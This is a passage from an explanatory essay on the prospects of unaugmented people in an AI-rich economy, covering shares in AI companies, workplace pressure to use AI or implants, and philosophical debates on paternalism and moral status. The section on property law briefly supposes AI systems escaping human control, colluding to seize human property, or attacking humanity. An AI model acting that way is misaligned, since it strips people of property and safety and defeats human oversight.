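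Giving people their own shares in AI companies would make the income harder to cancel, because the government would have to take property from millions of owners. A government could still do so, as Argentina did when it nationalized its private pension funds in 2008. People can also lose shares by selling them. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small group ended up controlling much of the country's industry.

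A ban on selling can prevent this. In 1971 the United States settled the land claims of Alaska Natives partly by giving them shares in new corporations. They generally can't sell these shares unless the shareholders vote to allow it. Trammell and Patel suggest a similar limit on how fast people can spend their capital, so that they don't use up what they and their heirs will have to live on.

Grants of compute would be less secure than shares. Trammell and Patel cite a depreciation rate of 30% a year for AI chips. At that rate, a grant of chips would keep about 3% of its value after ten years. The owner would have to keep reinvesting part of the income, and whoever ran the data centre could switch the chips off. A permanent right to a fixed fraction of a country's compute would avoid the depreciation, but the government would have to enforce it.

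National schemes would also leave out people in countries with little AI wealth. Poor countries have grown quickly by importing equipment for workers who had too little of it. Trammell and Patel expect this kind of growth to slow or stop once machines don't need workers, so these countries might have very little income to share out.

### Whether property law would last

Thompson finds it odd to assume that AI could do everything while people still controlled it under the property laws of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that such an AI would escape human control. If it didn't, he expects abundance would change how people think about property. Mowshowitz agrees that property rights are unlikely to survive, and quotes Oliver Habryka's remark that they haven't been robust to changes this large in the past.

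People could lose their position without anyone breaking the law. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares humans who live off an AI economy to the feudal aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, and doubts that these humans would stay in charge even if they owned all the capital at the start. Britain's landowners mostly kept their estates through industrialization, but wealth and political power moved to people who owned factories, mines and banks. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses the same comparison more hopefully, to illustrate how humans and AIs might come to share power peacefully.

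Mowshowitz argues that AIs would find it hard to do business without property rights, but would end up owning nearly everything if they had them. An AI that reinvested all its income would leave the retired man behind, just as his neighbour did. But denying AIs property might be more dangerous. In AXRP's *44* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue people would make them less likely to attack humanity.

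Hanson's hope that a shared legal system would protect humans may also fail. Mowshowitz argues that AIs could agree to take human property while respecting one another's. Human governments have done this to minorities. In 1942 the United States forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes into camps. Many lost their farms and businesses, while their neighbours' property stayed secure. So a legal system shared with AIs would protect people only if the law couldn't single them out.

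Public payments face the same danger, because a government that can't make AIs or their owners respect property probably can't tax them either. If AIs ignored human law altogether, augmented people would lose their property too. Unaugmented people would be in more danger than augmented people if humans still made the law but augmented people had most of the say.

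## Pressure to augment without compulsion

People who need a job may have to compete with others who have accepted an augmentation, so they may accept it too, even though nobody has ordered them to. People with enough income from property or transfers can refuse without risking their livelihood.

### Direct coercion and indirect pressure

*Neuroenhancement, Coercion, and Neo-Luddism* (Erler 2020) distinguishes several ways people can lose the freedom to remain unaugmented. Compulsion leaves them no choice, as when a government secretly puts a drug in the water supply. In direct coercion, someone with authority requires the augmentation, for example as a condition of a job. Hints from a manager also count. In indirect coercion, nobody requires augmentation, but an employer might hire the most productive applicants, who happen to be the ones taking a drug.

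Many philosophers wouldn't call this pressure coercion. On Alan Wertheimer's influential account, coercion requires a threat to violate someone's rights, and an employer who picks the best applicant makes no such threat. "Indirect pressure" is a more neutral term because it leaves open whether the pressure is wrong.

Erler also distinguishes two kinds of coercion by the alternatives open to people who refuse augmentation. He calls coercion conditional if they have acceptable alternatives, and unconditional if nobody could reasonably expect them to take any of the alternatives. Either kind can occur with or without an explicit requirement.

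| | Acceptable alternatives remain | No acceptable alternative remains |
|---|---|---|
| Direct coercion | One airline requires its pilots to take a stimulant, but others don't. | Every airline requires it, and a pilot of 55 has no other trade. |
| Indirect pressure | Stimulant users win most of the promotions at one law firm. | Stimulant users win nearly every job that pays a living wage. |

People can disagree about which alternatives are acceptable. Erler imagines that enhancers have raised academic standards so far that hardly anyone can earn a degree without them. Some would say that students then have no real choice, while others would point to good careers that don't need a degree. Erler doesn't think the person's own opinion should always decide whether an alternative is acceptable, because someone might reject every career except being a supermodel.

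Alternatives can also disappear gradually. Suppose a town has 100 bookkeepers and ten firms that employ ten each. A memory implant makes bookkeepers more accurate, and 60 of them get one. One after another, the firms start hiring on accuracy, which in practice means hiring people with implants. After six firms have done this, the 60 bookkeepers with implants fill those firms' 60 jobs, and the 40 who refused can still work at the other four. When a seventh firm follows, only 30 jobs remain for those 40 people, so ten of them must get an implant or leave the trade. The seventh firm made the same change as the first six, and no firm told anyone to get an implant.

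### A contest for one job

A simple contest shows why people might augment even when they would all prefer that nobody did. Two equally good candidates want a job worth 10 to whoever gets it. An augmentation costs 3, and if only one candidate has it, that candidate wins.

If neither candidate augments, each has an even chance of getting the job, and that chance is worth 5. If both augment, their chances are still even, but each has paid 3 and is left with 2. If only one augments, that candidate gets 7 and the other gets nothing.

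| | Rival refuses | Rival augments |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate refuses | 5 | 0 |
| Candidate augments | 7 | 2 |

Each candidate does better by 2 by augmenting, whatever the rival does. Both therefore augment and get 2 each, when they could have had 5 each if neither had augmented. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The augmentation brings only a positional gain, an advantage that disappears when everyone has it.

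Augmenting brings the same benefit of 2 whether or not the rival augments, but a refuser's expected payoff falls from 5 to 0 if the rival does. Someone who would give up 3 to keep their body as it is would rather refuse in either case. But if a payoff of 0 means they can't pay the rent, they may have to augment anyway.

Many augmentations would also do some good. Suppose this one makes each user more productive, which is worth another 4 to them whether or not they win the job. If both candidates augment, each now gets 5 − 3 + 4 = 6, compared with 5 if neither does, so universal augmentation is good for everyone willing to accept it. But a lone refuser still gets nothing, while the augmented rival gets 11. The rival could hand over 5, leaving the refuser as well off as if neither had augmented, and still have 6, but nothing in the contest gives the rival a reason to do so.

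An augmentation can create pressure even if it doesn't work. Erler points out that students could feel pressure to take a useless drug if enough of them believed that it raised grades. Better information would be the natural remedy. Since the drugs now on sale seem to help rested, healthy people only slightly, some of the existing pressure to take them may come from exaggerated beliefs about their benefits.

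The pressure to augment also depends on people competing mainly with one another. Restrepo's model implies that one person's implant no longer lowers another's pay once AI can do every job. Erler likewise accepts that worries about coercion may become irrelevant wherever machines replace workers, but he thinks fear of the machines could make augmentation more attractive until then. Pressure might therefore peak before AGI, then persist mainly in contests that only people can enter, such as elections and sport.

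### Students, pilots and office workers

Students are the usual example of indirect pressure. Garasic and Lavazza (2016), in *Moral and social reasons to acknowledge the use of cognitive enhancers*, cite a US government report that about 137,000 American college students start misusing prescription stimulants each year, with peaks at key points in the academic year. That is a small fraction of all students, though the figure leaves out those who had already started. The timing suggests that many take the drugs to study, but it doesn't show that they do so because of their rivals. Erler cites better evidence of this from studies in which some students said they felt pressure to use stimulants to get good grades.

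The US military has used direct coercion. Erler, citing the legal scholar Maxwell Mehlman, reports that pilots who refuse amphetamines can lose the chance to fly combat missions, which may damage their careers. Taking the drugs is partly in the pilots' own interest, because exhausted pilots are more likely to crash. The military has reportedly been moving to modafinil, which seems safer.

Many employers have begun to require AI tools, which are augmentations only in the broad sense. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase gave its engineers until the end of the week to sign up for AI coding assistants. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, held a Saturday meeting with those who hadn't. *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he accepted excuses such as having just returned from a trip, and fired those without a good reason.

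Other companies have tied AI use to promotion. The consulting firm Accenture began in February 2026 to track how often some senior staff logged in to its AI tools, and said it would consider only regular users for leadership roles. Burleigh (2026) adds in *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI* that KPMG grades staff on meeting its AI goals, and that people seeking promotion at Amazon's home-security company Ring must explain how they use AI. Accenture exempted staff in 12 European countries and people working on US government contracts, so it evidently doesn't need the rule everywhere.

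Some employers measure how much their staff use AI rather than the results. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that some workplaces require staff to use a set number of tokens, the small chunks of text that AI systems process. A worker could meet that target without doing anything useful.

It is hard to say how common such rules are. AI Central cites a survey of 1,295 business leaders by the website AIResumeBuilder, in which 58% said their companies required AI use, and a tenth of those said they fired people who refused. The 58% looks too high. *‘If you want to get promoted, you’ve got to do the things ...’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a late-2025 Gallup poll in which only 38% of companies had integrated AI to improve how they work.

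In April 2025 Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, announced that it would look for AI use when hiring and assess it in performance reviews. Employees asked whether the company wanted them to use AI for its own sake, and some customers deleted the app. Duolingo has since dropped the rule. Munis (2026), in *‘I’m not going to force you’*, reports that the chief executive, Luis von Ahn, now wants employees to do their jobs as well as possible, with or without AI. This removes the direct coercion but leaves indirect pressure. If AI makes some people better at their jobs, and the company rewards whoever does the job best, people who refuse AI will still fall behind.

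### What happens to workers who don't use AI

Data on workers who openly refuse AI are scarce, but Gallup has surveyed people who rarely or never use it. In *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, James and Pendell found that 62% of laid-off workers used AI once a year or less, compared with 50% of employed workers, which implies that these workers were about 1.6 times as likely as more frequent users to be among the laid-off. The link remained after Gallup accounted for age, education, industry and time since the layoff.

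The gap was larger in the technology industry. Bloomberg's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026) reports that Gallup predicted a 6% chance of being laid off for tech workers who used AI at least monthly and 18% for the rest. This estimate seems to rest on few people. The survey included about 660 unemployed respondents, and James and Pendell's figures suggest that 13% of them, fewer than 90, came from the technology industry.

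These numbers don't prove that avoiding AI costs people their jobs. Companies may have cut the kinds of work where AI was least useful, or people who try new tools may be better employees in other ways. Only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason, though employers don't always tell workers why they were chosen.

Not using AI is also different from refusing it. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* looked at employees whose organizations provide AI tools. Of those who never used them, 43% said they were ethically opposed, 46% preferred their current way of working, and 39% didn't believe AI could help with their work. Someone in the last group might change their mind when the tools improve. Fortune (2026) describes a lawyer who has tried AI for legal research but finds it tends to invent information.

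About half of US employees use AI once a year or never, according to the same Fortune article, so most people still have acceptable alternatives. A programmer who dislikes Coinbase's rule can look for another employer, although that is harder if the whole industry favours AI users.

Supervisors may also penalize workers for using AI. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. Employees who hadn't used AI had a 68% chance of being trusted, compared with 24% for those who had. An ambitious employee therefore has reason both to use AI and to hide it. The penalty gives workers who refuse AI some protection, but only where managers know who used it and can't judge the quality of the work directly.

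### When augmentations go out of date

Giving in to the pressure might not help for long. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that if augmentations keep improving, each group of augmented people will soon have to compete with a younger group that has something better. He calls this an "enhanced rat race". His *Yesterday's Child* (2019) applies the argument to gene editing, which could make children become obsolete the way old products do.

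If better genetic technology raised the average IQ of each year's babies by one point, a 45-year-old would be competing with 25-year-olds who averaged 20 points higher. That is a huge difference, although experience would make up for some of it. During the twentieth century, average scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade without making older workers unemployable. Sparrow's problem would be serious only if genetic technology raised scores much faster than that.

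Obsolescence matters most when people can't upgrade. Someone who uses an AI assistant can switch to a new model the day it comes out, while someone with an old implant may need another operation. Even keeping the old implant working can be difficult. Second Sight, an American company, stopped supporting its retinal implants around 2020, leaving more than 350 blind people with devices it would no longer repair. Those implants were treatments, but a company selling memory implants to healthy people could fail in the same way. People whose genes were chosen before birth can't get a newer selection at all.

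Sparrow concludes that people might reasonably prefer to ban some enhancements, because the later disadvantage could outweigh the original benefit. In the contest, if a better version comes out every five years and each brings only a positional gain, both candidates pay 3 each time and neither gets ahead. If each version also brings a real gain of 4, both are still better off buying it.

Cautious people have a reason to wait, since they might skip a poor first version and buy a better one later. Waiting doesn't help people who object in principle, but they might gain allies, because a person with an outdated implant would be in much the same competitive position as someone who had never had one.

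### The comparison with phones

Erler thinks indirect pressure to augment is, in itself, no worse than the pressure to own a phone or use a computer. He imagines an academic who rejects modern technology and wants to apply for jobs on paper, do without email and write by hand. Accommodating him would be kind, but Erler doesn't think a university would be wrong to refuse. Computers have made flying safer and medical research faster, and Erler thinks these benefits outweigh the loss of freedom for people who dislike computers. If safe augmentations brought similar benefits, he argues, we should accept the pressure to use them too.

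Rogelberg reports that Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, defended a direct requirement with a similar comparison. She said that nobody would have called it coercion to require someone to use a computer.

Erler makes exceptions when an augmentation does harm. If students really needed amphetamines to keep up with one another, the risks of addiction and heart problems might justify a ban backed by drug tests. But he warns against holding augmentations to a higher standard than familiar devices. People accepted mobile phones even though the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed their radiation as "possibly carcinogenic" in 2011.

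He also objects to augmentations that help people put up with bad treatment. An employer might cancel bereavement leave because a drug could keep grieving staff cheerful, or expect customer-service workers to take a pill to stay friendly when insulted. Another pill might make people happy to work 100 hours a week and uninterested in their friends. Erler would use legal limits on working hours to stop that pill from becoming unavoidable.

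Other harms would affect people's private lives. A drug that sharpened concentration at work might make it impossible to relax in the evening, and waiters who took memory enhancers might be unable to forget painful experiences. Erler would also protect people from pressure to get implants that hackers could break into. His exceptions all depend on side effects rather than on the pressure itself, so his objection would disappear if engineers fixed those side effects.

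He also wouldn't protect everyone who stays unaugmented. If an augmentation were dangerous for a minority with an unusual medical condition, he would give them something like disability benefits, but he would offer nothing similar to people who refuse because of religion, philosophy or taste. People who can't afford the augmentation lose out too, but they aren't coerced in his sense, because they couldn't comply even if they wanted to.

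### Replies to Erler

Erler's assumption that hardly anyone wants special protection for people who avoid modern technology is less clearly true now than when he wrote. In June 2023, 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to a life offline. Much of the amendment concerns data protection, so the result doesn't show that 94% care about people without phones, but voters evidently didn't find the idea of protecting them absurd.

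A second reply appeals to bodily integrity, the right to refuse unwanted interference with one's body. Unlike a phone, a drug or an implant goes inside the body. Erler agrees that this right rules out compulsion and most direct coercion. He suggests a possible exception for jobs where lives are at stake, and notes that some American hospitals have fired staff for refusing flu vaccines. But he doesn't think the right rules out indirect pressure, because an employer may fairly prefer people who do the job better.

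This seems convincing when people who refuse augmentation can earn a living another way, but less so when they can't. A nurse whose hospital requires an implant can look for work elsewhere if many hospitals in her city don't require one. A nurse in a city where no hospital requires an implant, but none will hire her without one, has less control over her own body, even though nobody has ordered her to get it. Erler's distinction between having alternatives and having none therefore seems more important than his distinction between direct and indirect coercion. Yet he holds that indirect coercion doesn't justify special safeguards even when people have no acceptable alternative.

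The comparison with phones is weaker still because some augmentations are hard or impossible to reverse. Someone who regrets buying a phone can throw it away, but removing a brain implant takes another operation, and nobody can undo embryo selection. A worker who accepts an implant to get a job still bears the implant's risks after the job ends. Pressure is easier to justify when people can try an augmentation for a month and then stop, as with an AI assistant, though relying on one for years might also have lasting effects on their skills.

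Erler deliberately leaves children out of his argument. Parents would face the same contest on a child's behalf, but the child would bear most of the risks, couldn't consent to them, and couldn't easily reject what the parents chose. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should keep important options available until the child can decide. This suggests delaying implants until then.

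Embryo selection is more difficult because parents can't postpone the decision. Refusing is also a permanent choice, and the child may grow up wishing their parents hadn't refused. On current evidence, refusing would mean forgoing only a few IQ points, so parents have little reason to feel forced. If the gains became very large, a right to refuse on a child's behalf would be much harder to defend than a right to refuse for oneself.

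### What the law forbids so far

The broadest official statement against pressure to augment is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, it calls on states to prohibit any direct or indirect pressure on individuals to use neurotechnology for enhancement. A brochure from three of UNESCO's national commissions says that use at work must be strictly voluntary and that workers must be able to opt out at any time. It also says that healthy children shouldn't use neurotechnology to improve their performance, and counts peer pressure at school as implicit coercion.

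The Recommendation is non-binding (UN News, 2025) and covers only some augmentations. The brochure defines neurotechnology as devices, systems and procedures that interact with the nervous system, which includes implants and brain-stimulating headbands but not embryo selection or ordinary AI assistants. Coinbase could therefore follow the Recommendation fully and still fire engineers for refusing to use AI.

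It is also not obvious how a government could prohibit indirect pressure. It could stop managers from hinting that staff should wear a headset or giving bonuses to those who do. But if an employer promotes the people who make the fewest mistakes without knowing who has an implant, there is nobody to prosecute. To prohibit all indirect pressure, a government would have to forbid either the implants or promoting people for good work.

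Several American states ban compulsory microchip implants. Wisconsin passed the first such law in 2006, forbidding anyone to require another person to have a chip implanted, with penalties of up to $10,000 a day. Voluntary implants remained legal, and in 2017 dozens of employees at Three Square Market, a Wisconsin company, accepted its offer of chips that could open doors and pay for snacks.

California's law, in force since 2008, goes further. It bars employers from making a job or promotion conditional on a chip, and from using any other means that would make a reasonable person accept a chip they would otherwise refuse. A court could read that broadly, but the law covers only devices that can transmit personal information. Chips that open doors don't make anyone much better at their job, so lawmakers gave up very little by banning compulsory ones. A ban on requiring an implant that halved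 surgical errors would meet far more opposition.

American law also gives some protection to people with religious objections. Employers must accommodate a worker's religious practice unless doing so would substantially burden the business. The Supreme Court strengthened this standard in 2023, in a case about a postal worker who wouldn't work on Sundays. A worker whose religion forbade implants could use the rule to challenge a direct requirement to get one, but it probably wouldn't entitle them to a promotion over a colleague who did better work.

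Rights to offline services protect people as customers and citizens. Since 2020 New York City has required most shops to accept cash, which helps people who have no bank card or don't want to use one. Similar laws could guarantee a paper form or a human clerk to people who refuse AI. But these services cost more per user as fewer people use them. A counter that costs $200,000 a year to run costs $20 per user if 10,000 people use it, but $2,000 if only 100 do. These laws also don't help someone who can't find clients because their competitors use AI.

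### Pressure that comes only from competition

A government can reduce purely competitive pressure to augment only by changing the conditions under which people compete. Erler considers a ban, a voluntary agreement not to augment, and taxes or licences that make augmentation less attractive.

When the gain is purely positional, a ban would raise both candidates from 2 to 5, so both should support it. Duke University adopted a similar ban in 2011 when it added the unauthorized use of prescription drugs for academic work to its definition of cheating. If augmentation also brings a real gain of 4, two willing candidates would each lose 1 under a ban. If one of them would have refused augmentation, the refuser would gain 5 from the ban and the other would lose 6. A society where most people wanted the augmentation would probably not vote for a ban. A national ban would also leave the country's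 companies competing with foreign ones that had augmented staff. Erler expects some people would turn to the black market or fake symptoms to get a prescription.

Under a voluntary agreement not to augment, each candidate still does better by breaking it. A tax could remove the temptation, but it would have to exceed 2 in the purely positional contest, and 6 when there is a real gain. That is twice the price of the augmentation. Erler adds that such a tax would worsen inequality if only rich people found it worth paying.

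Garasic and Lavazza suggest a duty to disclose the use of enhancing drugs in competitive settings. This could help unaugmented people when judges want to measure unaided ability, as a scholarship committee might. But an employer who only wants good results could use the disclosures to pick augmented applicants. Keeping augmentation secret from employers wouldn't help much either, because they would still see who did the best work.

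A government could instead guarantee a payment to whoever doesn't get the job. Suppose the payment is 4, ignoring the taxes that pay for it. If neither candidate augments, each expects (10 + 4) ÷ 2 = 7. A candidate who augments alone gets 10 − 3 = 7, which is no improvement. If the rival has augmented, refusing brings 4, and augmenting brings 7 − 3 = 4. A guarantee of 4 removes the incentive to augment for a purely positional gain, and a larger one would make refusing the better choice, without any ban or inspection.

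If augmentation also brings the real gain of 4, people will still want it, because it leaves them 4 better off than refusing. But with the guarantee, people who refuse have 4 to live on, so they can turn augmentation down. The guarantee would work even if people never agreed on whether competition counts as coercion, as long as the government kept paying it.

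## Whether equal rights survive large differences in ability

A guaranteed payment protects people who refuse augmentation only if they remain full citizens, free to spend the money as they like and to go to court if it stops. Many philosophers think ability affects moral standing only up to a minimum that nearly all adults pass, so even far cleverer people would owe unaugmented people equal respect. But equal respect might not preserve equal freedom, because augmented people could build a society that unaugmented people can't manage safely, then restrict them for their own good.

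### The threshold view

Adults differ greatly in how well they reason, yet killing a slow-witted man is the same crime as killing a brilliant one. Philosophers often explain this by treating equal status as a threshold. Everyone above it has the same status however well they reason, just as scores of 51 and 98 can both pass an exam.

Moral status is how much a being counts in its own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes the highest level as including a very strong presumption against destroying the being or experimenting on it. In a 2009 article that many later writers have responded to, the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that a being has this status if it can reason about what to do, answer to others for its actions and hold them to account. Being better at these things does not raise its status. On this view, an unaugmented human and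 someone with ten times the memory would be moral equals.

The threshold view doesn't explain all the protections people have. Newborns and some people with severe brain injuries can't answer for their actions, but killing them is still murder. Unaugmented people might therefore keep basic protections even if someone moved the threshold above them.

### Wikler's argument for paternalism

The philosopher Daniel Wikler argued that baseline humans could lose much of their liberty without anyone moving that threshold. Hanson quotes the central passages in *Future Incompetence*, on Overcoming Bias. Wikler's argument has five steps.

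1. Society restricts the liberty of people who can't manage ordinary affairs, in order to protect them.
2. What counts as ordinary depends on what most people can manage, because the majority arranges society to suit itself.
3. An enhanced majority could arrange society in ways that are too complex for baseline humans.
4. Baseline humans would then be unable to manage ordinary affairs.
5. So the enhanced majority could justifiably restrict their liberty, on the same principle that people accept today.

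Wikler describes people with mild intellectual disabilities who don't seem dull to themselves on certain kinds of farm but do when they move to the city, where life is harder to manage, even though their minds haven't changed. He asks whether enhanced people would be entitled to take away everyone else's rights, presumably with humanitarian intent, and answers, "In a word: yes." But he also wonders whether people should distrust self-appointed guardians, or whether they dislike the idea only because they would be the ones under guardianship.

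Wikler's argument doesn't depend on baseline humans mattering less. A guardian and the person in their care can have equal moral status, so defending equal status does not refute the argument.

*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* gives a classical liberal reply. It accepts that competent people may restrict incompetent ones for their own good, but denies that this lets enhanced people restrict normal ones. The reply works only if competence is a fixed standard, and the second step of Wikler's argument is that it isn't.

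A fixed standard would leave baseline humans free to sign complex contracts, but it would not keep them safe if those contracts really did put them in danger of losing their homes. They would also need a society simple enough to live in. Wikler says nobody supposes that people have a right to such a society, but disability law already goes some way towards it. Since 1990, American law has required many employers and businesses to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. By the same reasoning, an enhanced majority might have to offer baseline humans a simpler contract before it could forbid them to sign a complicated one.

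AI also makes the third step less certain. An assistant that explains a contract and warns of traps could let an unaugmented person manage affairs too difficult to handle alone. Wikler's argument is much stronger for someone who refuses both AI and implants.

### Driving, contracts and guardianship

Driving tests use fixed standards, so nobody loses a licence because other drivers have improved. Most American states require 20/40 vision for an unrestricted licence. But a government could change the roads to suit better drivers. At 30 metres per second, an unaugmented driver who takes one second to react travels 30 metres before braking, while an augmented driver who takes 0.2 seconds travels 6. If cars ran 10 metres apart and one braked hard, an augmented driver behind it could stop in time, but an unaugmented driver would crash. The government would then have good reason to keep unaugmented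 drivers off that road.

This fits Wikler's argument only partly. The ban would mainly be meant to protect other people, and someone barred from fast roads could still marry, vote and manage their own money. If cars drove themselves, augmented people might lose their licences too, and nobody would have much trouble getting around.

Finance is a better example for Wikler, because governments already restrict adults there for their own protection, even when they are competent in the ordinary sense. US rules have long reserved many private investments for people with an income above $200,000 or more than $1 million in wealth, not counting their main home. Since 2020, people with certain financial licences have also qualified. If the most valuable AI companies stayed private, a rule meant to protect baseline humans could keep them out of the investments they would most need to live on.

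With everyday contracts, the law usually restricts the seller rather than the buyer. Hardly anyone reads the terms of the software they use, but no government has taken away people's right to accept them. The European Union gives buyers 14 days to cancel most online purchases and makes unfair terms unenforceable. These rules protect people who don't understand a contract without requiring anyone to judge their ability.

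Guardianship is the closest match to what Wikler describes, but current law mostly doesn't support his fifth step, from being unable to manage ordinary affairs to losing one's liberty. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires courts to presume that an adult can make their own decisions, and an unwise decision isn't enough to prove they can't. Before appointing someone to decide for them, a court must find that they can't make a particular decision because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, and others must first have tried to help them make it. A healthy woman who couldn't follow augmented finance would have no such impairment, so a court couldn't appoint anyone to decide for her.

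The meaning of "impairment" could change, though. Doctors usually diagnose intellectual disability when a person has an IQ of around 70 or less and also has trouble with everyday tasks. Test publishers periodically reset the average IQ to 100. If augmentation raised the average by 30 points on today's scale, a person of average ability today would score 70 on the new test. If daily life had also become harder to manage, they might meet both conditions without having changed. A 30-point increase is far beyond what embryo selection can do now.

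Many countries have become less willing to accept Wikler's first step. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, gives disabled people the same legal capacity as everyone else, and the committee that monitors it wants governments to replace guardians with people who help them make their own decisions. France gave all adults under guardianship the vote in 2019. Guardianship remains common, but if an augmented majority copied the most recent reforms, it would help unaugmented humans make decisions and leave the final say to them.

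The history of literacy tests in the American South also supports Wikler's worry about self-appointed guardians. Officials used the tests to stop Black citizens from voting, often by judging their answers unfairly. Congress suspended the tests in most of the South in 1965 and extended the suspension to the whole country in 1970. A test of ability gives power to the people who set and mark it, and they would probably be augmented.

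### Whether augmented people could have a higher status

Unaugmented humans would be in much more danger if augmented people had a higher moral status. Buchanan doubts that this could happen. He argues that a person who became better at reasoning would presumably be an enhanced person, not a new kind of being. He accepts that people might be failing to imagine a higher status, but he will remain unconvinced until someone can describe what it would require.

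Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that there could be more than one threshold. A language school might sort students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish classes. Small differences within the intermediate class don't matter, but a student who improves enough moves up. If moral status works this way, all present humans could be in the same class and radically enhanced people in a higher one. Agar calls the radically enhanced people post-persons and everyone else mere persons.

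He also argues that nobody can describe the higher status because anyone who fully understood the kind of reasoning it required could do that reasoning, and so would already have the status. He therefore thinks we should defer to the sincere judgement of cognitively superior beings, as a moderately good mathematics student defers to a better one.

Agar argues that a moral status higher than that of persons probably exists. He points out that philosophers already recognize three levels, with rocks having no moral claims, sentient animals such as sheep having some, and persons having more. Reasoning ability could improve without limit, so he thinks it would be surprising if there were no level above persons.

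This is weak evidence because it rests on only three cases, and they differ in kind. Sheep can suffer, unlike rocks, and people can make and keep promises, unlike sheep. Agar doesn't identify anything comparable that post-persons could do and people couldn't, and his explanation of why he can't would work equally well if no such ability existed. Deferring to post-persons is also risky, because they would be judging their own importance. Many slaveholders sincerely believed that they were superior to the people they enslaved. But humans have the same bias when they decide that the top threshold is one they can reach.

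If there were a higher status, it could affect who lives and dies. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, whose argument Agar builds on, suggests that protection against being killed comes in degrees. It may be permissible to sacrifice a few nuclear workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town. But even if saving 1,000 people would justify killing one person, it might not justify killing a supra-person, McMahan's name for a being of higher status.

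Such emergencies are rare, so Agar worries more about what he calls supreme opportunities, in which sacrificing someone brings a large benefit instead of preventing a disaster. People allow lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find cures, but not on humans. He thinks post-persons might be justified in experimenting on mere persons for the same reason, and that human bodies might be especially useful because post-persons would have developed from humans. Agar assumes that post-persons would always act morally, so their victims would have a complaint only against whoever created the post-persons. He concludes that creating post-persons would be wrong.

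Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, argues that the comparison with monkeys is flawed because people often mistreat animals, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. The right comparison is a world in which people treat animals only as morality allows. Animals might not be worse off in that world than in one without people, especially if morality required people to make up for any harm they did.

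Douglas also argues that creating post-persons could be right even if it left mere persons worse off. He imagines an observer deciding whether to add people to a world that has only animals. The animals would suffer as a result, but it isn't clear that the observer should refuse, because many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives. This is a reasonable point about whether to create post-persons, but it offers no protection to baseline humans, who would be in the position of the animals.

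Even without a higher status, augmented people might be owed more of some things. Doctors who can save only one of two patients often choose the one who would gain more years of life. If augmented people lived for 300 years, the same rule could give them priority over baseline humans whenever treatment was scarce, even though both groups counted equally.

Baseline humans could lose political rights in a similar way. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, points out that adults bar children from voting and set up institutions that some people with cognitive disabilities can't understand. Super-enhanced people might claim the same right to set up better institutions that ordinary humans couldn't take part in. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, counts Buchanan among the philosophers who share concerns of this kind, despite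 his doubts about higher moral status. Buchanan worries that even if everyone kept the same moral status, enhanced people might in practice stop treating others as equals, or might change the main system of cooperation so much that others couldn't join in. This danger seems more realistic than Agar's because it requires only that powerful people neglect those they don't need, not that anyone discover a new level of moral importance.

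### A shared human nature

Fukuyama and Annas think the danger begins when people alter human nature. Fukuyama holds that everyone has equal rights because everyone shares a human essence, which matters more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence, and that changing this essence would remove the basis for equality. He adapted a line of Thomas Jefferson's to ask what would happen to political rights if technology could breed "some people with saddles on their backs, and others with boots and spurs". Annas feared violence between a new species and ordinary humans, which he called "genetic genocide".

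Basing equal rights on an essence that everyone has from birth would suit unaugmented humans, because they couldn't lose it by falling behind in ability. But that essence is hard to identify. In *The Uncertain Future Of Human Equality*, the political scientist Joshua Foa Dienstag argues that no single characteristic belongs to all humans and only to humans. He also notes that for thousands of years, powerful people saw no need to give rights to everyone in their species. Sharing a human nature with slaveholders did not protect the people they enslaved.

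Bostrom draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same history. By changing laws and attitudes, not human nature, Western societies have extended full status to men without property, to women and to people who aren't white. He thinks they could likewise recognize the dignity of both humans and posthumans. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect. In the past, people with power extended equal status to those without it, often after long campaigns by those excluded, whereas baseline humans would be trying to keep equal status as their share of power shrank.

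Cherry and Fan's *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity* (2026) still lists violations of human dignity and basic rights among critics' main objections to genetic enhancement.

### Bognar's two classes

In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) imagines a liberal democracy with free elections, good public health care and voluntary genetic enhancements that are safe, effective and affordable for almost everyone. In stories about a genetic underclass, usually only the rich can afford enhancement or a tyrant controls it. In Bognar's society, the only problem is that many citizens deeply distrust the government, companies and scientists.

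In these conditions, Bognar thinks two classes could develop through knowledge resistance, the rejection or avoidance of good evidence. He compares this to the refusal of Covid-19 vaccines. Distrustful people would become more suspicious of genetic enhancement because the science would be hard to follow, governments would regulate the technology closely, and a few large companies would probably dominate the market. Many people also believe that nature is kind and technology dangerous, or that genes define what a person is. Politicians could then turn these doubts into a matter of group loyalty.

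People with more education and more trust would tend to accept enhancement. Over time, they and their descendants would become healthier and more intelligent, live longer, and work together more productively. Families that refused would find it harder to get good jobs and university places. They might not be poor, and they would keep the vote and every other legal right, but they could gradually become a large underclass.

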